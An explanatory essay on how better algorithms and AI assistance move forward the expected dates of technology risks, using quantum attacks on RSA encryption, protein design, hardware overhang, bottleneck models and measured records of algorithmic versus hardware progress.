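# How algorithms and AI change the expected dates of technology risks

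## The question and the terms it needs

The date at which a technology becomes dangerous depends on both the machines and the methods they run. Quantum computers, for example, calculate with the states of single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, and a large enough one could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Engineers are slowly building larger ones, while mathematicians keep reducing the size needed to break the encryption.

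Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption system, would take a machine with 20 million physical qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the estimate to under one million. He kept the 2019 hardware assumptions: a square grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, a microsecond for each round of error checking and ten microseconds for the control system to react. The reduction comes from better arithmetic, better error correction and a longer calculation, which would take most of a week instead of eight hours.

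The number of years saved by a twentyfold cut in the required qubits depends on how fast the hardware grows. A speaker at PQCrypto (2025), a conference on post-quantum cryptography, extrapolated from Google's chips, which went from 72 qubits in 2022 to 105 in 2024. At that rate, a machine of 20 million qubits would arrive in 2088. A machine of one million qubits would arrive around 2072, sixteen years sooner. If qubit counts doubled every year, the same cut would save only a little over four years. In general, an advance that divides the required size by $k$ saves $\log k / \log g$ years, where $g$ is the factor by which the hardware grows each year, so a better algorithm saves the most time when the machines improve slowly. Neither 2088 nor 2072 is a serious forecast, because both rest on only two chips. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant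 quantum computers*, Google's researchers also warn against expecting gradual progress, because the field moves by overcoming barriers to scaling.

The case raises three questions. Do advances that don't require better hardware bring dangerous capabilities forward, or does some other obstacle still delay them? Does AI speed up such advances? And if a capability arrives earlier, does the harm arrive earlier too?

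The question about AI became concrete in spring 2026, when a team from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic published a design for a code-breaking quantum computer built from atoms. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever*, a language model had found the error-correcting code central to the design. Robert Huang, a team member, told Ostrovsky (2026), in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, that without AI the team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up. The same three questions apply to AI models that look for weaknesses in encryption directly, and to the prediction of protein structures, which has opened the way to designing new proteins, useful or harmful.

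### Public-key encryption and Shor's algorithm

Older forms of encryption require two parties to share a secret before they can exchange encrypted messages, but public-key encryption does not. Each user has a pair of keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or software update is genuine.

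A calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse links the public and private keys. In RSA, the public key contains a number $N$, the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from $N$ might take a classical computer billions of years. In RSA-2048, $N$ is 2,048 binary digits long, or about 617 decimal digits. ECC-256, the other main system at stake, relies on the difficulty of finding the secret number that connects two points on an elliptic curve.

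In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems efficiently. It factors $N$ by choosing a number $g$ and finding the period $r$ with which the remainders repeat when successive powers of $g$ are divided by $N$. For $N = 15$ and $g = 7$ the remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 before repeating, so $r$ is 4. Halfway through the period the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger cases need one more easy step, which is to find the common divisors that these two neighboring numbers share with $N$. A random $g$ works at least half the time. The hard part is finding the period when $N$ has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can evaluate the powers for many exponents in one combined state, called a superposition, and a final operation, the quantum Fourier transform, extracts the period.

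Post-quantum cryptography replaces factoring and elliptic curves with problems that should resist both ordinary and quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST finalised its main standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, so confidence in them rests on failed attacks. NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* cites more than three decades of research on the mathematics, and notes that seven years of public scrutiny exposed weaknesses in some rejected candidates. If an AI model found a comparable weakness in a system now in use, an attack might come sooner and need no quantum computer.

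### Qubits, error correction and decoders

Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can hold a superposition of the two, but small outside disturbances easily spoil that superposition. According to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025), factoring a 2048-bit number requires fewer than one error in ten billion logical operations, an error rate seven orders of magnitude lower than that of typical superconducting qubits.

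Quantum error correction bridges that gap by spreading one reliable logical qubit over many physical qubits. If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, using more physical qubits per logical qubit suppresses logical errors exponentially. Gidney's 2025 design uses 1,352 physical qubits for each active logical qubit and 430 for each idle one, which is stored more densely.

In each round of correction, helper qubits interact with the qubits that hold the data, and the machine then measures only the helpers, since measuring the data directly would ruin the computation. These measurements act as parity checks, and a classical program called the decoder uses them to infer which errors most likely occurred. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine can usually just record the correction and carry on, so the decoder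 may lag for a while. However, some operations depend on the decoder's results. A superconducting machine completes a round about every microsecond, and if the decoder cannot keep up on average, the backlog grows and the computation stalls at those operations.

One error-correcting code, the surface code, arranges qubits in a flat grid where only neighbours interact, and typically uses a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits for each logical one. Quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes use about ten, and as few as two in some recent designs. But they need interactions between distant qubits, so they are better suited to atoms that lasers can move around than to circuits fixed on a chip.

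### The protein structure problem

Cells build proteins as chains of amino acids, and each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is easy, but determining the shape in a laboratory, by X-ray crystallography or electron microscopy, can take months or years for a single protein. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence. A protein has far too many conceivable folds to try one by one, so faster computers alone could not solve the problem. It stayed open for about half a century, until DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many structures with near-laboratory accuracy in 2020.

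Protein design works in the opposite direction, from a desired shape or function to a sequence that should produce it. It can lead to new vaccines and enzymes, and in principle to toxins. The design itself is only a computer file, so someone still has to make the protein and test it.

### Bottlenecks, advances, milestones and risks

A bottleneck is the step or input that currently limits how soon anyone can reach a capability, so that improving anything else helps little. For example, researchers long assumed that factoring an $n$-bit number required at least $n$ logical qubits, because the arithmetic seemed to need a register that long. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a method that needs fewer. Gidney writes that their method ruled out an old trick for reusing the qubits that hold the input, so the number of input qubits became the limit again. A bottleneck can also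 move outside the mathematics. Chen and colleagues argue that this has happened in real-time decoding. For small codes, they say, the best decoders are fast enough on average, and the remaining difficulty is to keep data moving through the whole system without occasional long delays. A step can also be essential without being a bottleneck. Shor's algorithm requires the quantum Fourier transform, but Gidney and Ekerå found that the transform uses negligible resources compared with the arithmetic, so even a much better version would bring the machine hardly any closer.

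A non-hardware advance is a better algorithm, code, proof, design or prediction method that needs no better machine. Unlike a faster chip, a better decoder is a non-hardware advance, though it may need fast chips to run. For example, Senior and colleagues' neural-network decoder, AlphaQubit 2, was fast enough to keep up with superconducting qubits only in a slimmed-down version running on Google's AI accelerators. For the surface code, that version kept up only with groups of up to 241 physical qubits.

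Estimates that change the algorithm and the machine together are harder to classify. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Londe and nine co-authors, nearly all at the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. They did real algorithmic work, adapting Gidney's arithmetic to a new layout, but they also assumed a different kind of superconducting qubit, the cat qubit, free of one of the two basic types of error. If that error strikes a qubit about once an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. The gap between Gidney's million qubits and these figures therefore doesn't measure progress in algorithms. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a company building atomic quantum computers, made a similar complaint about the Oratomic design, telling Ostrovsky that shrinking the machine is "very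 easy" if "you just assume better qubits".

A capability milestone is a specific task becoming possible, such as factoring a 2048-bit RSA number within a week. A lower estimate of what that task requires is not a milestone, since no existing machine could do anything new on the day Gidney published one. Some milestones are poor guides to the danger. Quantum computers factored 15 in 2001 but had still not factored 21 by August 2025. In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Gidney (2025) explains that 15 happens to need very few operations and 21 needs far more, and he disagrees with people who take the delay as proof that the field has stood still.

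A risk timeline is the expected date at which a capability can do serious harm, given the state of defences by then. The technology's arrival date is one of several inputs. For example, an attacker can intercept encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once a quantum computer exists, which NIST and others call "harvest now, decrypt later". Information that must stay secret for decades is therefore exposed as soon as someone sends it. The digital-rights group EFF distinguishes this threat from forged authentication, which is possible only if a working quantum computer exists while systems still trust the old signatures.

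Some invented dates show why the separation matters. Suppose a better algorithm moves the machine from 2040 to 2035, and everyone finishes replacing vulnerable signatures in 2033. The forger gains nothing from the earlier machine. But a medical record that someone intercepted in 2026, and that should stay private until 2038, is no longer safe. Replacing the encryption in 2027 would protect later records but not that one. In practice, the two replacements also proceed at different speeds. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the company already uses ML-KEM for traffic in Chrome, while signature keys are harder to replace because they last longer and sit in many more places.

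Deadlines for replacing encryption are easily mistaken for forecasts of when it will be broken. Draft US guidance would deprecate systems vulnerable to quantum computers after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Gidney does not expect a quantum computer large enough to break these systems by 2030, but he supports the dates because he prefers security that does not depend on slow progress.

### What kinds of evidence exist

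Nobody can rerun the last decade without a particular algorithm to see how much later a milestone would have come, so all the evidence on the three questions is indirect to some degree.

Economic and mathematical models show what happens when only some steps of a process speed up, but they cannot show which steps those are in quantum computing or biology. Historical records provide better factual evidence because they allow a direct comparison of gains from algorithms and hardware on the same problem. But people tend to keep such records for problems where progress occurred, and an average over past decades doesn't predict when the next breakthrough will come.

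Comparing engineering estimates that assume the same hardware isolates the effect of the algorithm, which is why the pair from 2019 and 2025 is useful. The absolute numbers are less reliable. Gidney and Ekerå warned of "large systemic uncertainties" and offered their results as ballpark figures for cryptographers. Laboratory demonstrations test the assumptions behind these estimates, but only at the scale of the experiment. Chen and colleagues contrast a small code running for a few dozen rounds with a much larger one that must run for millions of rounds while coordinating many logical qubits.

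Results obtained with AI show that it can contribute to an advance. How much time it saved is usually the researchers' own guess, because no second team did the same work without it. Failed attempts are also seldom published. Even when AI shortens the search, other work may take as long as before. Huang and his colleagues spent months verifying what the AI had proposed. Studies can track which scientists adopt a tool such as AlphaFold and what they produce with it, but early adopters may differ from other scientists.

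Randomised trials address that problem by assigning people to work with or without AI. Trials of biological risk must substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones, and the models tested may be out of date by the time the results appear. Expert forecasts cover the whole path, including defences that no trial or resource estimate includes. But forecasts are judgements, often by people who have read the same resource estimates, so agreement among forecasters is weaker confirmation than it seems.

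## What models of bottlenecks predict

### Two curves that meet

The simplest model of an arrival date consists of two curves. One is the hardware available at time $t$, written $H(t)$. The other is the hardware that the task requires, $R(t)$. Engineers push the first curve up, better algorithms push the second down, and the milestone arrives when they meet. If the hardware grows by a factor $g$ each year and the requirement shrinks by a factor $d$ each year, the wait is

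$$t^* = \frac{\log(R_0/H_0)}{\log g + \log d}$$

where $R_0$ and $H_0$ are today's values.

Suppose a task needs 1,000,000 qubits, the best machine has 100, and that number doubles every year (a rate chosen for convenience). The machine has to grow 10,000-fold, which takes 13.3 doublings, or 13.3 years. If the number of qubits the task needs also halves every two years, the gap closes by one and a half doublings a year, and the wait falls to 8.9 years.

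Suppose someone unexpectedly finds an algorithm that cuts the requirement tenfold, which is equivalent to 3.3 doublings. The discovery brings the date forward by 3.3 years in the first case but only 2.2 in the second, where the gap was already closing faster.

A forecast changes only when progress differs from what the forecaster expected. A forecaster who assumes that the requirement halves every two years already expects a tenfold drop by about year 6.6, and if the drop comes then, the forecast stays at 8.9 years. If it comes in year 2, when the forecaster expected only a twofold drop, the requirement is a fifth of what was expected, and the arrival date moves about a year and a half earlier, provided that the halving continues from the new level. But if the discovery merely brought forward improvements that would otherwise have come later, the requirement stays flat until the old trend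 catches up with it, and the arrival date doesn't move. Two years without any improvement delay the arrival date by about eight months.

In a well-known forecast of this kind from 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with roughly human abilities and how fast the industry's computing power was growing. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges her premises impressively correct and her conclusion about twenty years too late. The formula shows how easily good premises can produce a wrong date, because an error in a rate accumulates over the whole wait. In the qubit example, a twofold error in today's requirement shifts the date by only eight months, but if the requirement halves every year instead of every two, the milestone moves from 8.9 years away to 6.6.

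Real requirements fall in jumps rather than along a smooth curve, which is a serious problem for the model. The twentyfold cut between the 2019 and 2025 estimates for RSA-2048 averages one halving every 1.4 years, but that average comes from only two papers. Over long periods, the jumps can still add up to something like a trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 survey of technological records, describes the energy of particle accelerators as a series of S-shaped curves, with each new design restarting growth after the previous one had run into diminishing returns. When a forecast depends on one or two discoveries, assigning a probability to each is more honest than assuming a trend. In the first qubit example, if the tenfold improvement has a 10% chance of being found each year, there is about a 65% chance that it comes within ten years and the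 milestone arrives at year 10. There is a 25% chance that it comes too late to matter and the milestone arrives at 13.3 years. In the remaining 10% of cases, the milestone arrives in between, when someone finds the algorithm.

Progress in algorithms and progress in hardware also affect each other. The consultant John D. Cook points out that faster algorithms can increase the demand for faster machines because they make larger problems worth solving. Hardware can also affect progress in software. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), slower growth in computing power slows the growth of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the exponential growth of computing power will eventually slow because larger expansions involve longer delays.

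### When the hardware is already there

When the milestone arrives on the day of discovery, people get little warning. In year 12 of the example, the best machine has about 410,000 qubits and the best known algorithm needs a million, so anyone following the hardware would expect at least another year of safety. Then someone finds the algorithm that needs only 100,000 qubits, a size the best machines reached two years earlier.

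Quantum attacks on RSA are still far from having the hardware they need, so a better algorithm would only shorten the wait, and defenders can watch the machines improve in the meantime. If someone found a mathematical weakness that ordinary computers could exploit, defenders would have no hardware progress to track, because the computers already exist, and the attacker might keep the discovery secret.

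AI researchers call the second situation a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Many copies of the first such system would then soon be running. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives one reason to expect this with neural networks. Training one takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it, so the hardware used to train one could run many. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a while.

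A field can go from having spare resources to running short of them within a few years. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Vast amounts of text already existed in digital form and most office work already happened on computers, so AI companies could expand very quickly. By May 2026, AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, but demand was growing even faster, and rents for four-year-old chips were rising.

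Most of the debate about overhang concerns proposals to pause AI development. Suppose governments banned progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips continued to improve. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger systems, and capabilities might jump to where they would have been without the ban. Society would have had less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

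AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of other technologies for a precedent and found only one that came close. The land speed record stalled in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very fast progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend before it stalled again. The post suggests that such cases are rare because governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and talented people leave a restricted field, and the supplying industry slows down when it loses a major customer.

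A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post objects that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The post's point about lost customers partly answers this, since AI is one of the main markets for the chips that provide this computing power. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares a model in which developers catch up with the old curve after a pause with one in which they only resume their old rate of progress. Its author expects the truth to be somewhere in between but does not know where.

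The search for precedents is decent evidence that bans on other technologies have rarely produced a rebound. It is weaker evidence about discoveries, because it deliberately excluded pauses with technical causes, which are the ones that matter when an algorithm is the bottleneck. One of the excluded pauses, in fibre-optic cables, looks very much like an overhang. Progress followed a clear trend, paused, and then sped up until it had caught up with the trend. The pause occurred because the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once, while most earlier transitions had needed only one.

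### Speeding up one stage

An algorithm is often only one stage of a longer project. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule for such cases, which he originally applied to programs running on several processors. If a stage takes up a fraction $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In a ten-year project where the search for a method takes three years, $p = 0.3$. If AI makes the search 100 times faster, it takes eleven days, but the other seven years remain, so the whole project runs about 1.4 times faster. A tenfold faster search already gives most of that gain, a factor of 1.37, and an instantaneous one would give only 1.43.

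Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the same arithmetic in AI research. They consider an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI helps to improve. If the computing costs of the two simply add up, the overall efficiency $A$ follows from the efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$ of the parts:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

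When the two parts are equally efficient, a 1% improvement in the second raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the second part has become ten times more efficient, another 1% improvement adds only about 0.09%. Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them academic economists, call the result a growth spurt, in which progress is fast while the part that is easy to improve still matters, then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other part. Each part can also have its own limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, optimizing it further can at most double its speed.

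Applying the law requires knowing the stages in advance, but solving one step often exposes another that nobody had listed. If an AI produces hundreds of candidate attacks or proofs, for example, checking them may grow from a minor task into the main one. This extra work makes the real gain smaller than the calculated one, so the formula still gives an upper limit on what the faster stage can contribute by itself.

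AI may help with several stages, so this is not an upper limit on what it can contribute. In the ten-year project, suppose that AI also makes the remaining seven years' work twice as fast. The whole project then runs 2.8 times faster. Doubling the speed of the remaining work adds far more to the overall speedup than making the search a hundred times faster did. This is a reason to be careful with spectacular examples such as the Oratomic code, because finding the code was only one stage of the work.

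### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that the stages follow one another and that none can stand in for another. Economists use a more flexible formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With two equally important inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, the output $Y$ is

$$Y = \left(X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is near zero, the inputs must be combined in nearly fixed proportions, just as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, and extra wheels are useless. Whenever $\sigma$ is below one, the scarcer input limits output however plentiful the other becomes, hence the name "weak link".

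At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula reduces to $1/Y = 1/X_1 + 1/X_2$, the same expression as for the two algorithms. If both inputs start at 1, output is one half. If $X_2$ then becomes infinite, output rises only to 1, so unlimited progress in one input at most doubles output. In general, output can grow by at most a factor of $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which is extremely sensitive to the elasticity.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Largest possible gain from unlimited progress in one of two equal inputs |
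|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this idea to whole economies. It draws on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the economy approaches full automation without ever reaching it. Growth stays steady instead of exploding, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are indispensable.

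Charles Jones has since tried to measure the effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which estimates how much US productivity would have grown after 1950 if machines had kept improving at their historical rate but had taken over no new tasks from people. It finds that 87% of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines for the same tasks soon stopped helping much, and most of the gain came from extending machines to new tasks. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because the paper is a preliminary draft and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

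Critics reply that sufficiently capable AI could replace the scarce input. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to this point. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider, mainly because its author expects automation sooner. Jones and Tonetti's model does let a machine fully replace a worker within any task, but more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In their more extreme scenario, growth becomes explosive only when machines have taken over the last of the weak links, around 2060.

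The relevant elasticity for AI research is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure whether researchers' labour can replace experimental computing, and they describe it as inconclusive. Because the limits in the table rise so steeply, almost any prediction remains possible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI systems able to automate their own development could become dramatically more capable within months, even on fixed hardware.

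The meeting-point model implicitly assumes one side of this dispute. Only the ratio of $H$ to $R$ matters in it, so halving the requirement has the same effect as doubling the size of the machine. That seems reasonable for a qubit estimate, at least until the algorithm's requirement nears the smallest machine that could do the job. It is less safe for AI, because Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in AI training pay off mainly at large scale. They offer an extreme version in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is the computing power used for training. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, a better algorithm does not raise capability until computing power also increases.

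### Progress that speeds up progress

All of these calculations treat the rate of algorithmic progress as given. But the rate could rise if AI improves algorithms and better algorithms improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips if the product of three quantities exceeds one: how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, how much AI capability adds to research effort, and how much algorithmic efficiency adds to capability.

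They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. They take the first quantity to be about 1 and the third about 6.5, so the second has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research roughly 15% more productive. To estimate the actual value, they start with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points over the period, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though the authors think the engineers' figure is too high.

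The margin may now be smaller, because the estimate is an average over the period since early 2025 and the authors expect the effect of each point to be growing. A crossing might not be visible at the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a similar model that a system can enter the self-amplifying regime before any acceleration appears, and that rapid progress can also occur outside it. A past rate of decline in $R(t)$ could therefore prove too low for forecasts with the meeting-point model, although a faster decline in AI's own computing needs may not carry over to quantum algorithms or biology.

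Weak links also delay benefits more than they prevent harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking a single link can do great damage. He gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The builder of a quantum computer needs good qubits, error correction, a fast decoder and much else, and can't finish until the slowest of these is ready. But an attacker who wants to read encrypted messages needs only one route, such as a quantum computer, a mathematical weakness or a mistake in the software, so progress on any of them can bring the date forward.

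## Measured records of algorithmic progress against hardware progress

To use the model of two meeting curves, a forecaster needs a value for $d$, the factor by which better algorithms shrink the hardware requirement each year. Some computing problems are old enough that researchers have measured $d$ for them.

### Old programs on new machines

The cleanest way to measure algorithmic gain is to run an old program and a new one on the same problems and the same machine, then take the ratio of their running times. Running one unchanged program on an old machine and a new one gives the hardware gain.

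*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured both algorithmic and hardware progress for two kinds of optimization. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to run a factory. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks. On the same modern processor, the best solvers of 2020 were on average about 9 times faster than those of around 2001 at linear problems and about 50 times faster at mixed-integer ones. Old code ran about 20 times faster on the modern processor than on a Pentium III. For mixed-integer problems, algorithms therefore improved by about 22% a year and hardware by about 16%, while for linear problems hardware improved faster than algorithms.

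These averages cover only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations of solvers could finish within a day. In one standard collection of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even on the modern machine, while the new ones typically solved each of those in less than two minutes. No single speed-up factor captures this change, because the result depends on how failures are counted. If each failure counts as one hour, the new solvers are 37 times faster, and with a limit of 24 hours they are 335 times faster. A scoring rule that penalises failures heavily gives a factor of 8,125. For the date of a capability milestone, the problems that became solvable matter more than the average speed-up. Koch and colleagues almost always attribute a problem becoming solvable to better algorithms. Once a problem is easy, further speed-ups come mostly from hardware.

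*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a much larger speed-up of 780,000-fold for mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015 from better software alone. But a study that Koch and colleagues summarise compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of one leading solver, CPLEX, and found an average gain of only 68-fold. For both figures to hold, software would have had to improve more than 11,000-fold between 2007 and 2015, which is hard to reconcile with a 50-fold gain over two decades. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in which problems were chosen and how failures were treated.

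Solver companies also have a commercial interest in these numbers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed and analysed one of the best-known benchmarks. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019) reports that in 2018 Gurobi advertised its lead over two rivals using 99 problems from a collection meant to be used as a whole. Gurobi apologised, and the rivals withdrew from Mittelmann's independent tests.

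Algorithmic progress can also slow down, even in a field famous for it. Gurobi (2017) cites a production-planning model that took 1.5 hours to solve with the 1997 version of CPLEX and 59 seconds with the 2003 version, but adds that linear programming algorithms had improved little since 2004.

### Which problems to count

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records for logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. She concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Chess programs, for example, gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, roughly half of that from hardware, although the estimates are noisy.

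Grace's evidence on satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, shows that measured progress depends on how the test problems are chosen. Solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, but surveys that picked their test problems afterwards showed much faster progress. Grace trusts the competitions more because the organisers choose the problems before they know the results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a later experiment in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on a computer from 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on a 2019 computer. Both combinations solved about as many problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

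*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) went further to avoid relying on famous successes. Science advisers to the US president had claimed in 2010 that algorithms had "vastly exceeded" hardware in many areas, but their evidence came only from linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson took 113 problems from 57 textbooks and traced the algorithms for each through more than 1,100 research papers. They compared how the worst-case number of steps grows with the input size, $n$, without running the programs.

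One example is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first method, from 1977, needed about $n^3$ steps, and by 1982 another method needed only about $n$. The speedup is therefore about $n^2$, which is a million for a list of a thousand numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. How much the algorithm improved depends on the size of the problem, and the same holds for the whole sample.

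| Size of the problem | Median improvement per year | Share of problems where algorithms improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Rates of improvement varied enormously around the median. For just under half of the problems, algorithms improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. For 14% they improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a method whose running time grows as a power of $n$ replaced one whose running time grows exponentially.

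Counting steps can mislead because the count ignores constant factors. Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of the fastest matrix multiplication methods, whose constants are enormous. They could check the constants for 65% of their problems, and found that they seldom changed the result. In linear programming, the ellipsoid method has a good theoretical guarantee on its running time, but nobody has made it perform satisfactorily, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). Versions of the simplex method lack that guarantee but work very well in practice.

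### Factoring on classical computers

Of these records, factoring bears most directly on the threat to encryption. According to Grace, the largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220 around 2010, or about 5.5 digits a year. The computation used to set each record also grew, by a factor of about 10,000 after 1990. She did not settle how much of the growth in digits came from hardware, but the theory of the two main factoring methods allows a rough estimate.

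Both methods collect many numbers that break down completely into small primes, then combine them into two squares whose difference is a multiple of $N$, which usually reveals a factor. The quadratic sieve was the leading method around 1990. The number field sieve, which took over the records in the mid-1990s, works with smaller numbers, and these break down more often. Leaving out lower-order terms, the numbers of steps are

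$$T_{QS} = e^{\sqrt{\ln N \,\ln\ln N}} \qquad T_{NFS} = e^{1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}$$

If the factoring record is taken as 110 digits in 1990 and 220 in 2010, the share of the gain credited to better methods depends on which method is used to measure the effect of computation. With the quadratic sieve, 10,000 times more computation would have raised the record from 110 to about 160 digits, so computation contributed about 50 of the 110 new digits and better methods about 60. With the number field sieve, 10,000 times less computation than the 220-digit record took would have been enough for about 142 digits, so better methods contributed only about 32 digits and computation about 78.

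Better methods therefore account for between 30% and 55% of the growth, depending on which change comes first in the calculation. The range is wide because extra computation helps more with the better sieve. The split is crude, since the terms left out of the calculation matter at these sizes. The 10,000-fold increase in computation also includes more machines and longer runs, so faster chips account for only part of the remaining growth.

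The number field sieve's advantage grows with the length of the number being factored. By these formulas, the two methods tie at about 124 digits. At 220 digits the number field sieve needs about 70 times fewer steps, and for RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, almost a billion times fewer. But RSA-2048 would still take roughly 200 billion times as many steps as a 250-digit number. If computing power doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 75 years. The factoring record has also fallen behind its old trend of 5.5 digits a year, which would have reached 250 digits by about 2015. Researchers first factored a number of that length in February 2020.

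Shor's algorithm belongs with the 14% of cases, because the number of steps it takes grows only as a power of the length of the integer being factored. Sherry and Thompson excluded quantum algorithms from their sample because no suitable machines existed.

### Conflicting estimates for AI

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that training a model to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, an average improvement by a factor of about 1.7 per year.

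The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analyses more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, which compounds to a factor of roughly 22,000. Moore's law, the long-standing trend in chip improvement, would give a factor of about 32 in ten years.

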